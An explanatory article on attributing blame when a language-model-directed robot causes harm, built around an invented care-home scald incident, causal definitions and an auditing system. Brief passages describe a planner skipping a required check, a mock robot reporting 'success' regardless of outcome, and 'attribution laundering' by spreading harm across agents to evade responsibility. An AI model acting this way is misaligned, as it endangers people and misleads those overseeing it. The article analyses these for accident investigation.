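# Finding the cause when a robot directed by a language model does harm

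## How a robot with a language-model planner works, and where a failure can begin

Many robots now use a language model to turn a person's request into a series of steps. Other software carries out the steps by finding objects in camera images, working out how the arm should move and driving the motors. When such a robot injures someone or breaks something, the cause may be the request, the steps, the software's interpretation of the camera images, the movement, or several of these. Failure attribution means working out which part, person or step the failure came from. A manufacturer needs to know this to repair the right component, and a court may need to know it to decide who should pay compensation.

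The robot's software is divided into layers, each with its own defined inputs and outputs. The planner is a language model, often one that also takes images, that turns an instruction into steps for the robot. Perception software turns sensor data into statements about objects, people and positions. Each step goes to either a fixed skill or an action model. A fixed skill is a ready-made routine, such as closing the gripper. An action model, which papers call a vision-language-action model (VLA), is a learned model that turns camera images and a short instruction into robot movements. The controller is the fast, low-level software that drives the motors towards a commanded position or force. A safety layer of independent limits and stops can override all the other layers.

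### An invented incident

In the following invented incident, a care worker tells a care-home robot to "clear the table, and be quick". A jug of hot water is on the table and a resident is sitting nearby. Times are measured from the instruction.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.2 s | Perception reports to the planner that the jug is empty, with a confidence of 0.58. The jug holds hot water. |
| 2.0 s | The planner orders the robot to carry the jug to the sink. Its rules tell it to check any container reported with a confidence below 0.8, and it orders no check. |
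| 9.4 s | The jug slips in the gripper, whose force a limit caps at 15 N. |
| 9.9 s | The hot water scalds the resident. |

The perception system made an error, though it gave its result a low confidence score. The planner failed to apply a rule that would have caught the error. The user had asked the robot to work quickly, and its grip then failed. Nobody could tell from the scald alone which of these problems to fix.

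### From the request to the motors

The table below follows a request downwards. The rates are typical ones, and they vary a good deal between robots.

| Layer | Input | Output | Rate | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A person's wishes | Words, spoken or typed | Once a task, plus corrections | A recording or transcript |
| Planner | The instruction, standing rules, results of earlier steps, often images | The next step, as text or a function call | One step every second or every few seconds | Readable orders, sometimes written reasoning |
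| Perception | Camera images, depth readings | Labels, positions, confidence scores | Several to tens of updates a second | Its reports, and the images behind them |
| Fixed skill or action model | A step; for an action model also images and joint positions | Target positions or movements | About 3 to 10 predictions a second for many action models | A skill's name and settings, or rows of numbers |
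| Controller | Target positions or forces | Power to the motors | Tens to hundreds of cycles a second | Joint positions, motor currents, forces |
| Safety layer | Speeds, forces, distances, stop buttons | A limit or a stop | Continuous, at about the controller's rate | Which limit acted, and when |

Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming* explains how to connect a robot to Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner the company released in July 2026. The developer declares each thing the robot can do, such as driving to a named point, as a function with a name, a description and parameters. The planner receives camera frames, text and sound through a session that stays open for the whole task. To order an action, it sends a message with the function's name and arguments. The developer's program runs that function on the robot and sends back a result, which the planner uses to choose the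 next step. Physical actions carry the setting "BLOCKING", which makes the planner wait until the robot has finished. An investigator with a record of this exchange can compare each order with the information the planner had received by then.

Between those messages the planner receives very little. The session accepts at most one video frame a second, and frames alone don't trigger a response, so Google suggests a "heartbeat" routine that sends the latest frame every second with a prompt to inspect the scene and decide what to do. In the jug incident the scald comes half a second after the slip, so a planner on that schedule might not receive a frame showing the slip until the resident was already hurt. Its lack of output between 9.4 s and 9.9 s would then not indicate a planner fault.

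A perception score of 0.58 should mean that reports with that score are right 58 times in 100, and engineers call scores calibrated when this holds. Even with calibrated scores, reports at 0.58 will be wrong about 42 times in 100, so one such error does not prove a defect. An investigator would need many past reports to tell whether the scores ran too high.

Further down, words give way to numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card (a developer's short summary of a model's workings and limits), gives the action model's inputs as text, images and the robot's own body readings, and its output as numerical values. Action models are also slow by the standards of motors: *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists eight models that take between 100 and 330 milliseconds for a prediction. Many therefore produce a batch of movements at a time.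 In a test that *vla.cpp* (2026) describes, a robot arm carried out 25 movements at 20 a second, then stood still until the next batch arrived. The average rate follows from

rate = S / (L + S·Δt),

where S is the number of movements in a batch, L the wait for a new batch and Δt the time between movements. On four different computing set-ups the wait ranged from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds, and the measured rate fell from 17.7 movements a second to 5.0. Each batch lasts 1.25 seconds, and all of it rests on an image from before the batch began. If a jug slips early in a batch, this kind of action model cannot respond for more than a second, and only the controller or the safety layer could act sooner.

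Other systems separate the slow and fast parts so that the arm doesn't have to wait. In the framework of *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), a remote computer runs the action model while a process on the robot's side sends commands one at a time at the controller's rate. The framework also records the time of each sensor reading and the origin of each action, so an investigator can trace a movement back to the image it was based on. The devices' clocks need to be calibrated first. If an offset of more than half a second went uncorrected, the scald could appear before the slip in the log of the jug incident.

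The controller's record needs to be read alongside those of the layers above, even though it looks the most reliable because it consists of measured positions and forces. Two gripper fingers can hold up a load of at most 2μF by friction, where F is the force of each finger and μ is the friction coefficient between finger and jug. With F = 15 N and, for illustration, μ = 0.5, the limit is 15 N, the weight of about 1.5 kg. An empty jug weighs far less than that, but one holding a litre of water may come close. The force cap can therefore be high enough for the jug as perception reported it but too low for the actual jug.

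For the safety layer, Google DeepMind advises developers to surround the action model with a planner that judges whether the task itself is safe, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. International standards cover some of these protections. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, from the newsletter Autonomous Intelligence, describes how the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, incorporated most of an earlier text on limiting a robot's force and on slowing or stopping it as people approach. The revision also now treats collaboration with people as a property of the application rather than the machine, so an arm gentle enough to touch a person may still be unfit to carry hot water past one.

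Some planners now also perform safety functions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that this planner halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed once the area was clear. Such a stop is useful, but an investigator should not count it as an independent safety layer, because the planner fault that produces a dangerous order may also prevent the stop.

### Three designs

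Robots differ in how much of this chain exists as separate parts. SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022, had a language model choose from a fixed list of skills. For each skill, the language model estimated how well the skill's description fitted as the next step, and a second learned model estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current situation. The robot ran the skill with the highest product of the two estimates. Suppose that, after a request to wipe up a spill, "pick up the sponge" scores 0.5 for fit and 0.8 for success, while "pick up the towel" scores 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.40 and 0.27, so the robot picks up the sponge. If the sponge turns out to be the wrong choice, an investigator can see from the record that the language model's estimate led to it, because the success estimate favoured the towel. Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues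 (2026), in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, note that SayCan did not model what state an action would produce, so it had no way to represent that a tilted jug spills.

Some current tests still have the planner choose from a fixed list of actions. *SafeRelBench* (2026), a benchmark for household safety, has the planner output one action at a time from a list that includes OPEN, PLACE_INSIDE and WAIT, along with a "caution" field for any safety reminder. Each decision therefore has a name, a position in the sequence and sometimes a stated safety concern.

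Most of Google's current material describes a planner that instructs an action model. In an example close to the jug incident, Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* describes a planner that breaks "clean up the table" into a plan and calls the robot's own functions, a specialised grasping model or an action model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner that observes the room, works out the steps, coordinates with the action model and tracks progress until the task is done. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer action model. According to Hansen and Xu, the planner can hand movement over to any action model, including one from another developer, and can work on the next step while the robot is still performing the current one. The planner and action model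 involved in a failure may therefore come from different companies, and the planner may have based an instruction on a scene that the robot has since changed.

In this design an investigator can still read the step, "carry the jug to the sink", but not the choices the action model made in carrying it out, such as where to grasp, how fast to move and which way to go round the resident. A planner and an action model that each perform well also may not perform well together. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, tested an action model that succeeded in 80% of single tasks in a simulated kitchen. When a planner combined such tasks in sequence on a robot that also had to move about, 19% of runs succeeded. Their review traced the failures to planning, to where the robot had stopped and to the movements of the arm. They needed video, the planner's exchanges, the robot's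 states and the simulator's own record of where objects were, which has no equivalent in a real care home.

A single action model can also run the robot alone. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes two-armed assembly in which camera images go directly to an action model on a remote server, and its output is converted into robot commands and sent directly to the controllers. Each cycle has to fit into 100 milliseconds. The model's calculation takes 70 to 80 milliseconds and image transfer takes at least 1.5 to 3, which leaves 17 to 28 for the network. This loop produces no readable plan. Google DeepMind considers it a safety advantage that its action model outputs only physical actions, because the model cannot write harmful text. But the lack of text also makes failures harder to investigate. If such a model carries a full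 jug past a resident, the record contains only the images that went in and the numbers that came out. It doesn't show whether the model treated the jug as empty, or treated it as full and carried it anyway. To find out, the investigator has to alter the images or the instruction and run the model again, or examine its internal activity.

Finding the cause of a failure therefore gets harder as a system produces fewer statements that someone could check against the world. SayCan produced a named skill and two scores, a planner with an action model produces a sentence, and an action model alone produces numbers. A system with fewer parts has fewer handovers at which information can get lost, but also fewer places where an investigator can see what one part passed to the next.

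A planner that reads images itself removes one of those places. In Google's *Task orchestration*, the planner receives a photograph and a request to put a blue block into an orange bowl. It has to find both objects, calculate their coordinates relative to a given origin and call functions that move the arm and work the gripper. The printed output begins with commands to open the gripper and move the arm to 160, 440. If a real arm went to the wrong spot after such a command, the planner might have mistaken another object for the block, located the block badly or got the subtraction wrong, and the command would look the same in each case. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* shows a partial remedy, a prompt that makes the planner return a list of labelled points before anything moves. It also advises developers to repeat a query and average the results where precision matters, since the coordinates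 vary between answers.

The figure 0.58 exists only because the robot in the jug incident has a perception system separate from its planner. If the planner had read the camera image itself, the record might contain only the order to carry the jug. In that case, nobody could tell whether the planner had classified the jug as empty or had never assessed its contents.

### Fault, failure and harm

A fault is a defect or error in one layer. A failure is the task going wrong, and harm is injury or damage that results. In the jug incident, the planner's omission of the check is a fault, the slip at 9.4 s is a failure and the scald is the harm. Each can occur without leading to the next. If the jug had been empty, the same fault would have occurred but the robot would have cleared the table. The jug would have slipped but hurt no one if the resident had been out of the room.

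A robot can also do harm while completing its task, such as by splashing someone on the way to the sink. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated runs against formal safety rules. Action models that succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28% of runs, and in a simulated kitchen 38 to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule. A broken rule in a simulator is not an injury, but an investigator who examines only the runs that the robot's software marked as failed will miss many of the dangerous ones.

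A planner's faults are the easiest to list because its output is text. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, distinguish five: a step uses the wrong object, a step gives the right object the wrong place or state, the steps are in the wrong order, a necessary step is missing, or steps contradict each other. The unchecked jug is an example of a missing step. Wang and colleagues add that a planner can lose track of what the robot has already done. Pacaud and colleagues also list faults in executing a step: the gripper reaches the object but does not close, a grasp or push misses, an object ends up in the wrong place or state, or the robot uses the wrong object. The last two also appear among the planning faults, in nearly the same words. A video of a robot lifting the wrong cup can't show whether the plan or its execution was at fault, so an investigator also needs the text of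 the step.

The perception system may mistake one object for another, miss a person behind a chair, misjudge a distance or give a guess too high a confidence score. Google warns that lighting and low colour contrast affect detection. A controller may overshoot its target or press too hard or too lightly. A safety layer may set too loose a limit, or stop an arm so abruptly that the arm drops its load. The instruction may be ambiguous or leave out something the speaker knows, such as what is in the jug.

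Lists of what goes wrong in practice often mix such faults with events. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation*, include occlusion, collision, grasp failure, slipping objects, misrecognition and blocked paths among the typical problems of deployment. Misrecognition is a fault of perception, but a slipping object is an event that almost any layer could have caused. In the arm test in *vla.cpp*, every failure across 80 runs happened as the arm released a cup, which shows when the failures happened but not which layer caused them.

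Other faults belong to no single layer and arise at a handover, where each side may work as its designers intended:

- Between the instruction and the planner, speech recognition may drop a word, or the planner may treat "be quick" as permission to skip a check.
- Perception may hand the planner a label without its score. Had the planner in the jug incident received only the word "empty", its order would have broken no rule, and the fault would lie in the interface.
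- A planner may order a step that the robot cannot perform from where it stands. Wang and colleagues found many runs in which the robot reached the right part of the kitchen and stopped at a spot from which the arm could hardly do its work.
- An action may rest on an old picture. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that what a remote model returns describes the scene when the camera took the image, and the scene may have changed by the time the robot moves.
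- A stop order may come too late. Oruganti and colleagues describe a robot that drives towards a set point while its planner watches for the object it wants. By the time the planner has processed the image and sent the order, the robot has passed the object. Their own system avoids this by leaving both the search and the stopping to the fast layer.
- The report that goes back up to the planner may be false. The sample program in Google's *Task orchestration* answers every order with "success", which does no damage there because the robot is a mock-up. A developer who connected a real arm and left that line unchanged would have a planner that announced a completed task whatever the arm had done.

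So far, video provides only a rough check on such reports. Hansen and Xu had Gemini Robotics ER 2 sort video frames into five bands of task progress, and it chose the right band 57.4% of the time. A planner's statement that a step is complete is therefore weak evidence that the robot completed it.

Some faults occur before the robot receives its first instruction. The terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbid safety-critical uses of the planner and name healthcare as an example. A company that built a care-home robot on the planner would probably have broken those terms before the robot did anything, and investigators would not find the breach in any record of what the layers did on the day of the harm.

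## What it means to say that one layer caused the harm

Courts usually test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. If it would not have, the cause is called a but-for cause. Three faults or limits in the jug incident meet this test. If perception had reported a jug full of hot water, the planner would not have sent it past the resident. If the planner had ordered the check that its rules required, the check would have found the water. If the force limit had been 25 N instead of 15 N, the gripper could have held the full jug. Any one of these changes would have prevented the scald, so the test gives no reason to prefer one cause over the others.

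The but-for test yields other causes too. Without the care worker's request the robot would not have moved, and if nobody had filled the jug there would have been nothing to spill. The test is good at ruling out things that played no part, such as a faulty wheel sensor on a robot that was standing still, but it does little to help choose among the causes that remain.

Each answer also rests on an assumption about what the robot would have done instead. A correct report from perception would have prevented the scald only if the planner had then handled the full jug with care, rather than ordering the same journey. Investigators can test such assumptions by counterfactual replay, in which they restore the situation before a step, change one thing and continue the run.

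Evidence about a layer's general record does not establish that the layer caused a particular harm. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims of actual causation, such as that one man's 30 years of smoking caused his cancer. A trial showing that the planner skips one check in ten supports only a general claim. The manufacturer can repair that fault, but skipping the check may have made no difference on this occasion, for example if the check would have used the same camera and returned the same wrong answer.

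### Where the but-for test breaks down

The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to do the harm, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose two planners share control of the arm, each orders it to speed up, and either order alone would make it throw the water over the resident. Without one order, the other would still cause the scald, so neither is a but-for cause and the scald appears to have no cause. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, warn that a system could exploit overdetermination by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable software agents until no single agent is a but-for cause. They call this "attribution laundering".

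The other standard hard case in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) is preemption, in which one cause overtakes another. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test even though her rock broke the bottle. The same problem would arise in the jug incident if the arm had been due to swing round at 9.7 s, fast enough to throw the water over the same resident. Because the jug slipped at 9.4 s, the swing would have spilled nothing, but the slip would fail the but-for test even though it spilled the water.

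Omissions, such as a stop that nobody sent, raise a different difficulty because the but-for test counts too many of them as causes. If a supervisor had stopped the arm at 9.0 s, the resident would not have been hurt, but the same is true if a remote operator, a night manager or a passing visitor had stopped it. A log has no entry for any of these missing stops. Deciding which ones count requires something besides the causal facts, usually a duty to send a stop.

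For robots, omissions seem to be the most common of these difficulties. Du and Chen (2026) compiled 42 public entries on robot accidents, many from US workplace-safety agencies, for *Audita*, a proposal for auditing accidents among robots and software agents. They classed 11 as missing safeguards, such as a power lockout that nobody applied. Another 7 involved machines that started unexpectedly during maintenance, which they model as a failure to order a stop before the worker went in. They found no accident with two causes that were each sufficient on their own. Where several things had gone wrong, the accident would not have happened without all of them, as in the jug incident. The records may miss some cases with two sufficient causes, because an investigator who stops at the first won't record the second.

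### A definition that handles the hard cases

Halpern's definition modifies one that he and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published in 2001. It starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables and an equation for each variable that other variables determine. For the jug incident, let E be 1 if perception misreports the jug, N be 1 if the planner orders no check, G be 1 if the grip is too weak for a full jug, and H be 1 if the water scalds the resident. The equation for the harm is

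H = min(E, N, G),

so H is 1 only when all three are 1.

Write M for the model, u for the background circumstances and φ for the harm. X stands for one or more variables, and x for the values they had. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and those circumstances, an arrow means "set to", and ¬ means "not". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The supposed cause and the harm both happened.
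2. There is a set of variables W, whose actual values were w, and a different setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. If X changes while W stays as it was, the harm does not happen.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test. E, N and G in the jug incident each pass that test, so each counts as an actual cause.

The set W matters when one cause overtakes another. In the example of the slip and the swing, the model needs a variable for whether each event spilled water on the resident. Only the slip did. If we hold "the swing spills water" at its actual value, no, and remove the slip, the resident is unhurt, so the slip is an actual cause. Removing the swing never prevents the scald, whichever other variables stay fixed, so the swing is not a cause. Halpern treats the two rocks the same way, by holding fixed the fact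 that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle.

This result depends on the extra variables. If a model contains only the slip, the swing and the scald, and either the slip or the swing is enough to cause the scald, its equation is the same as the one for two orders that are each sufficient for harm. A log that records which commands the layers sent, but not whether each took effect, supports only this simpler model, so an investigator cannot tell from it which of two faults did the damage.

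If each of two orders was enough to produce the harm, no choice of W makes either one a cause by itself. Preventing the harm requires changing both, so the pair is the cause and each order is part of it.

The answers don't always match legal practice. Halpern imagines company A putting 100 kg of pollutant into a river and company B 60 kg, after which the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 kg is enough, the two together are the cause. If it takes 80 kg, only A is a cause, because B's 60 kg changes nothing. Halpern notes that the law typically counts B as a contributor even then.

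Some of the definition's results also look wrong on any reading. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there. The drinker survives, and under the definition the antidote is a cause of the survival. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that equations alone were not enough and added a theory of what normally happens, so that an investigator can set aside far-fetched alternatives. He accepts that people can show that a definition of causation is useful but cannot prove that it is right.

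### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change before this cause made the difference. Something that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. At 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is already decisive and has degree 1.

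In the jug incident, correct perception, a check or a firmer grip would each have prevented the scald without any other change, so k = 0 and each of the three failures has degree 1. If two orders to speed up were each sufficient to cause the harm, one would have to be removed before the harm depended on the other, so k = 1 and each has degree 1/2. With three such orders, each would have degree 1/3. The degrees in the jug incident add up to 3, so they are not shares of the harm and could not be used to divide a compensation payment.

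Researchers disagree about how the formula fits the modified definition. Chockler and Halpern built it on the original one, which allows other variables to take values they never had, and k counts those changes. The modified definition only holds variables at their actual values, so Sardianos and colleagues conclude that the formula does not apply. They report how many agents' behaviour they had to hold fixed, and do not call that number a degree of responsibility. Du and Chen use

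1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the number of variables that have to change together and |W| the number held fixed. For two sufficient orders, X contains both and W is empty, which again gives 1/2. For the slip that overtook the swing, their formula gives 1/2, because one variable has to stay fixed, while Chockler and Halpern's count gives 1. Du and Chen avoid the conflict by discarding overtaken commands before they grade anything. An investigator who reports a degree therefore needs to give the formula and the model with it.

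Sardianos and colleagues also propose a measure that separates the two kinds of incident directly. Let v(all) be the drop in the probability of harm when all the agents are suppressed, and v(a) the drop when only agent a is. Their measure is

(v(all) − the sum of every v(a)) / v(all).

If the three contributions to the jug incident came from three agents, each v(a) would be 1 and the result would be (1 − 3)/1 = −2. For the two sufficient orders, the result would be (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A value near 1 means that the agents caused the harm together and that none of them could have prevented it alone by staying inactive. The measure is still a proposal, and Sardianos and colleagues have not studied how it behaves when an incident mixes the two structures.

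Neither kind of number reflects what an agent could have known. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame that does. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility over all the situations that were possible given its information before it acted, weighted by their probabilities. The planner had a report of "empty" with a score of 0.58. Suppose that the score was calibrated, so the report had a 0.42 chance of being wrong, and that every wrong report meant a jug of hot water that would slip and scald someone. The planner's degree of blame for skipping the check is then 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0 = 0.42. If perception had reported "empty" as certain, the planner's blame would be 0, but its responsibility would still be 1.

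People can disagree about what information to use when judging blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if judged by what the doctor knew, but high if judged by what a doctor should have known. Similarly, a lawyer could argue that a care-home robot's planner should never treat a camera's report about a jug as certain.

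### The related legal test

In law, the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test deals with overdetermination by defining a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. An investigator looks for a set of conditions that were all present and were together enough for the harm. A condition in the set is a cause if the set would not be enough without it. In the jug incident, the misreport, the missing check and the weak grip form such a set, and removing any one leaves it insufficient, so all three are causes. Where two orders to speed up are each sufficient, each forms its own sufficient set, so both are causes, although neither passes the but-for test.

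Halpern has compared this test with structural definitions more than once, including in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). His 2008 paper gives conditions under which a version of it is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition. Du and Chen prove that, in models where adding a fault can never make the harm less likely, a condition is a NESS cause exactly when it belongs to some actual cause under the modified definition. For these models, an investigator can use the same analysis to give a court both the legal test's yes-or-no answer and the degree.

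Robots can fall outside that class of models because the same command can protect or injure people, depending on the situation. An emergency stop usually prevents harm, but one that is too abrupt can make an arm drop its load and injure someone. The two tests are not guaranteed to match in such cases, so the investigator would have to work through both.

### Why a cause is not yet a culprit

Du and Chen's system, Audita, reports its findings under the four headings of negligence law. Duty is the set of rules that bound each party at the time, and breach is each party's violations of those rules. Causation is the graded analysis above, and harm is the injury or damage and its severity. A party counts as culpable only if it breached a duty and was a cause of the harm.

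The table applies this to the jug incident. The planner's duty comes from the incident as described, and the other duties are plausible additions.

| Part or person | Degree | Duty | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1 | Give calibrated scores | None, if past reports show that the scores were calibrated |
| Planner | 1 | Order a check of any container reported below 0.8 | Yes |
| Controller | 1 | Keep the grip within 15 N | None |
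| Person who set the 15 N limit | 1 | Choose a limit that suits the loads | Unknown, because the robot's log holds the limit and not the reasons for it |

There is now one clear breach and one open question, in place of four equal degrees of responsibility. Parts other than the planner may still be worth changing. A higher force limit might prevent more accidents than a planner that follows instructions more reliably, and the cheapest place to add protection can be with a party that committed no breach.

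Audita works from signed messages, each of which names its author, the earlier messages it acts on and its intended effect. Before assigning grades, the system checks whether that effect happened and contributed to the harm, and drops commands whose effects never happened. Du and Chen test this with pairs of incidents whose message transcripts are identical, so anyone who reads only the transcripts must give the same answer for both. In one incident, two orders to speed up both reach the machine, and Audita gives each sender a grade of 1/2. In the other, a lockout blocks the second order, and Audita gives its sender 0 but still records that sender's breach. Audita then tests the remaining causes by replay and reports only those whose removal lowers the risk of harm.

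Its guarantees depend on three assumptions, and a robot in a care home would strain at least two of them:

- **Exact replay.** Investigators can run every component again with identical results. A planner that a company serves over the internet may change or give varying answers, and replay then yields only a statistical estimate.
- **A complete channel.** The parties influence one another only through recorded messages. Robots also do so through the physical world, as when one moves a jug and another's camera sees it in a new place. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulation off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though Audita did not assign too much to anyone in 1,200 incidents.
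- **Secure keys.** Nobody has stolen a signing key, so a signature shows who sent a message.

Du and Chen prove that even a perfect record has a limit. Wherever honest mistakes are possible, no standard of breach that depends only on what a party sent and received can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. A party that followed every rule but caused harm through an honest mistake would have to be both cleared and caught. Perception in the jug incident is such a case if its scores were calibrated. To catch its error, an auditor would need to know what was in the jug, and identifying the contents was perception's own task.

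An attacker can also manipulate a test that considers causation but not duty. Du and Chen simulated an attacker that issued a harmful command only after an innocent party had sent an ordinary message. The harm would not have happened without that message, so the innocent party was a but-for cause. In 600 incidents that used this attack or a related one, the innocent party's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time. Audita never classified the innocent party as culpable, because that party had broken no rule.

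### How well Audita did in tests

In Du and Chen's first test, language models worked together on school mathematics problems as a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. Some of their failures came from faults that the researchers had put in. The score was the total gap between the reported degrees and the correct ones, so lower is better. A language model that read the log and named a culprit scored 0.589. The version of Audita that is not given the right answers scored 0.159.

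More than half of that improvement came from the duties, since Audita scored 0.408 without them. The correct degrees also took duties into account, which favoured a method given a list of them. The closest rival, which divides responsibility by each agent's average contribution, scored 0.223 but did better than Audita when the agents ran on the weakest of three models. Audita also depends on replaying runs. On another benchmark's 184 logs, which nobody could replay, a reduced version named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3 to 51.1% for language-model judges.

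The physical incidents come from CulpaBench, a collection of more than 1,000 simulated accidents in a factory with several robots. Some have no culprit, because an event in the surroundings caused the harm. Language-model judges named a culprit in 100% of runs on these cases, although their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita named nobody in 300 such incidents. This is the most useful result for investigators, because it gives them a reason to establish that anyone was at fault before asking a language model who was.

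Audita's own error on the main CulpaBench cases was zero, but Du and Chen built the incidents to fit the kind of causal model that Audita uses, and calculated the correct answers from the same definition of responsibility with separate code. The result therefore shows that the program applies the definition correctly, but not that the definition would identify the right party after a real accident, where investigators have to build the model themselves. The simulations also count harm as a robot coming within half a metre of a person, so they don't test anything like a slipping grip or a misread jug. Du and Chen have not yet tried the system on physical robots.

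In another experiment, Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, and the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. In the jug incident, if the planner's rule had required a check only below 0.5, a report at 0.58 would have needed none, and the same order followed by the same scald would have involved no breach. Whoever writes the rule therefore strongly influences the verdict, and they argue that a verdict should always be reported with the standard used to reach it.

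It is also unclear whether people would accept these degrees of responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched participants' judgments. They therefore keep cause, responsibility and accountability as separate findings and leave the verdict to others.

### The objection from systems safety

Many safety engineers think it is a mistake to search for a responsible party. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that the most useful accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about every factor, including social and organisational ones. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), people and machines keep a safe system's hazards within limits, and an accident means that this control was inadequate somewhere. CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP)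 is the matching method of investigation. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists the pair among four widely used systems methods for analysing accidents.

Lecture notes on CAST from MIT OpenCourseWare list what an investigator should identify for each component: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the reasons for them in its surroundings, and the errors in its picture of the process it was controlling. In the jug incident, the planner was responsible for checking doubtful containers, and its unsafe action was to order the journey without a check. One reason in its surroundings was an instruction to be quick. The error in its picture of the scene was that the jug was empty.

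The same questions then apply to the people who designed and deployed the robot. Someone chose a force limit too low for the robot to hold a full jug. Someone wrote the checking rule as text for a language model to follow, although ordinary software could have blocked any order that lacked a check. Someone decided that a robot should clear hot drinks while residents were at the table. An investigation that ended with "the planner breached its duty" would leave all three decisions in place for the next robot.

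Leveson's criticism applies to chain-of-events explanations in general. In slides hosted by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, she points out that some people with lung cancer never smoked, so anyone looking strictly for direct causes would have to conclude that smoking does not cause the disease. She argues that such a search misses problems spread through a whole system. She asks whether the chain-of-events model gives the most useful explanation for preventing accidents, without calling the model false. The Energy Institute's industry guidance, *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), similarly encourages companies to move from a culture of blame to one of learning.

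Du and Chen reply that CAST is meant to explain how and why an accident happened, while insurers, regulators and courts also have to establish who was responsible and to what extent. They intend Audita's record to serve both purposes, and its verdict to inform a human decision about liability, not replace it. The reply is fair, because an injured resident still has a claim for compensation after the manufacturer has learned from the accident.

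But the two methods start from different material. Audita's calculation covers parties that sent recorded messages or had a registered duty to act. It may therefore leave out the engineer who chose the 15 N limit months earlier and the manager who bought a planner whose terms forbid use in healthcare. The Halpern–Pearl definition does not exclude them. An investigator could add a variable for the choice of force limit, and that choice would be a but-for cause with degree 1. The investigator has to think of adding the variable first, and CAST's questions about surroundings and management are a good way to find such variables before anyone calculates a degree.

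## What reviewers and language models find when they read the record of a failure

Most investigations begin with someone going through the video, the planner's messages and the robot's logs to decide where the run went wrong. Investigators still need this step when they use the formulas for causes and degrees of responsibility, because they have to find the possible errors before putting them into a causal model.

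### How reviewers labelled 81 failed runs

Wang and colleagues set out in detail how they did this reading for their simulated kitchen robot. The robot attempted 20 tasks five times each, and 81 of the 100 runs failed. Reviewers chose one primary error for each failed run:

1. They compared the expected result of each subtask with the recorded state and marked every mismatch, such as a missed grasp, an unsuitable stopping place or a skipped subtask.
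2. They looked at the planner's next three attempts. If a retry or another approach completed the subtask, they dropped the error.
3. They dropped any other error that the robot corrected later in the run.
4. From the errors that remained and prevented completion, they chose the earliest.

The label therefore goes to the original error, not its consequences. If the gripper closes on nothing and the robot never picks the object up, a later failure to place the object counts as a grasping failure. If the robot picks the object up on a second try and then puts it in the wrong place, that counts as a placement failure.

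| Category | Failures | Share | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task planning | 17 | 21.0% | Wrong target, subtasks in the wrong order |
| Navigation and base position | 21 | 25.9% | Stopping where the arm cannot do its work |
| Manipulation | 43 | 53.1% | Empty grasps, misplaced or dropped objects |

The action model had succeeded in 80% of single tasks, and part of the fall to 19% occurs because every subtask must succeed. If each subtask succeeded independently with probability 0.8, a task with H subtasks would succeed with probability 0.8^H, which averages 41% over the 20 tasks. The remaining gap suggests that subtasks are not independent, for example because one leaves the robot badly placed for the next.

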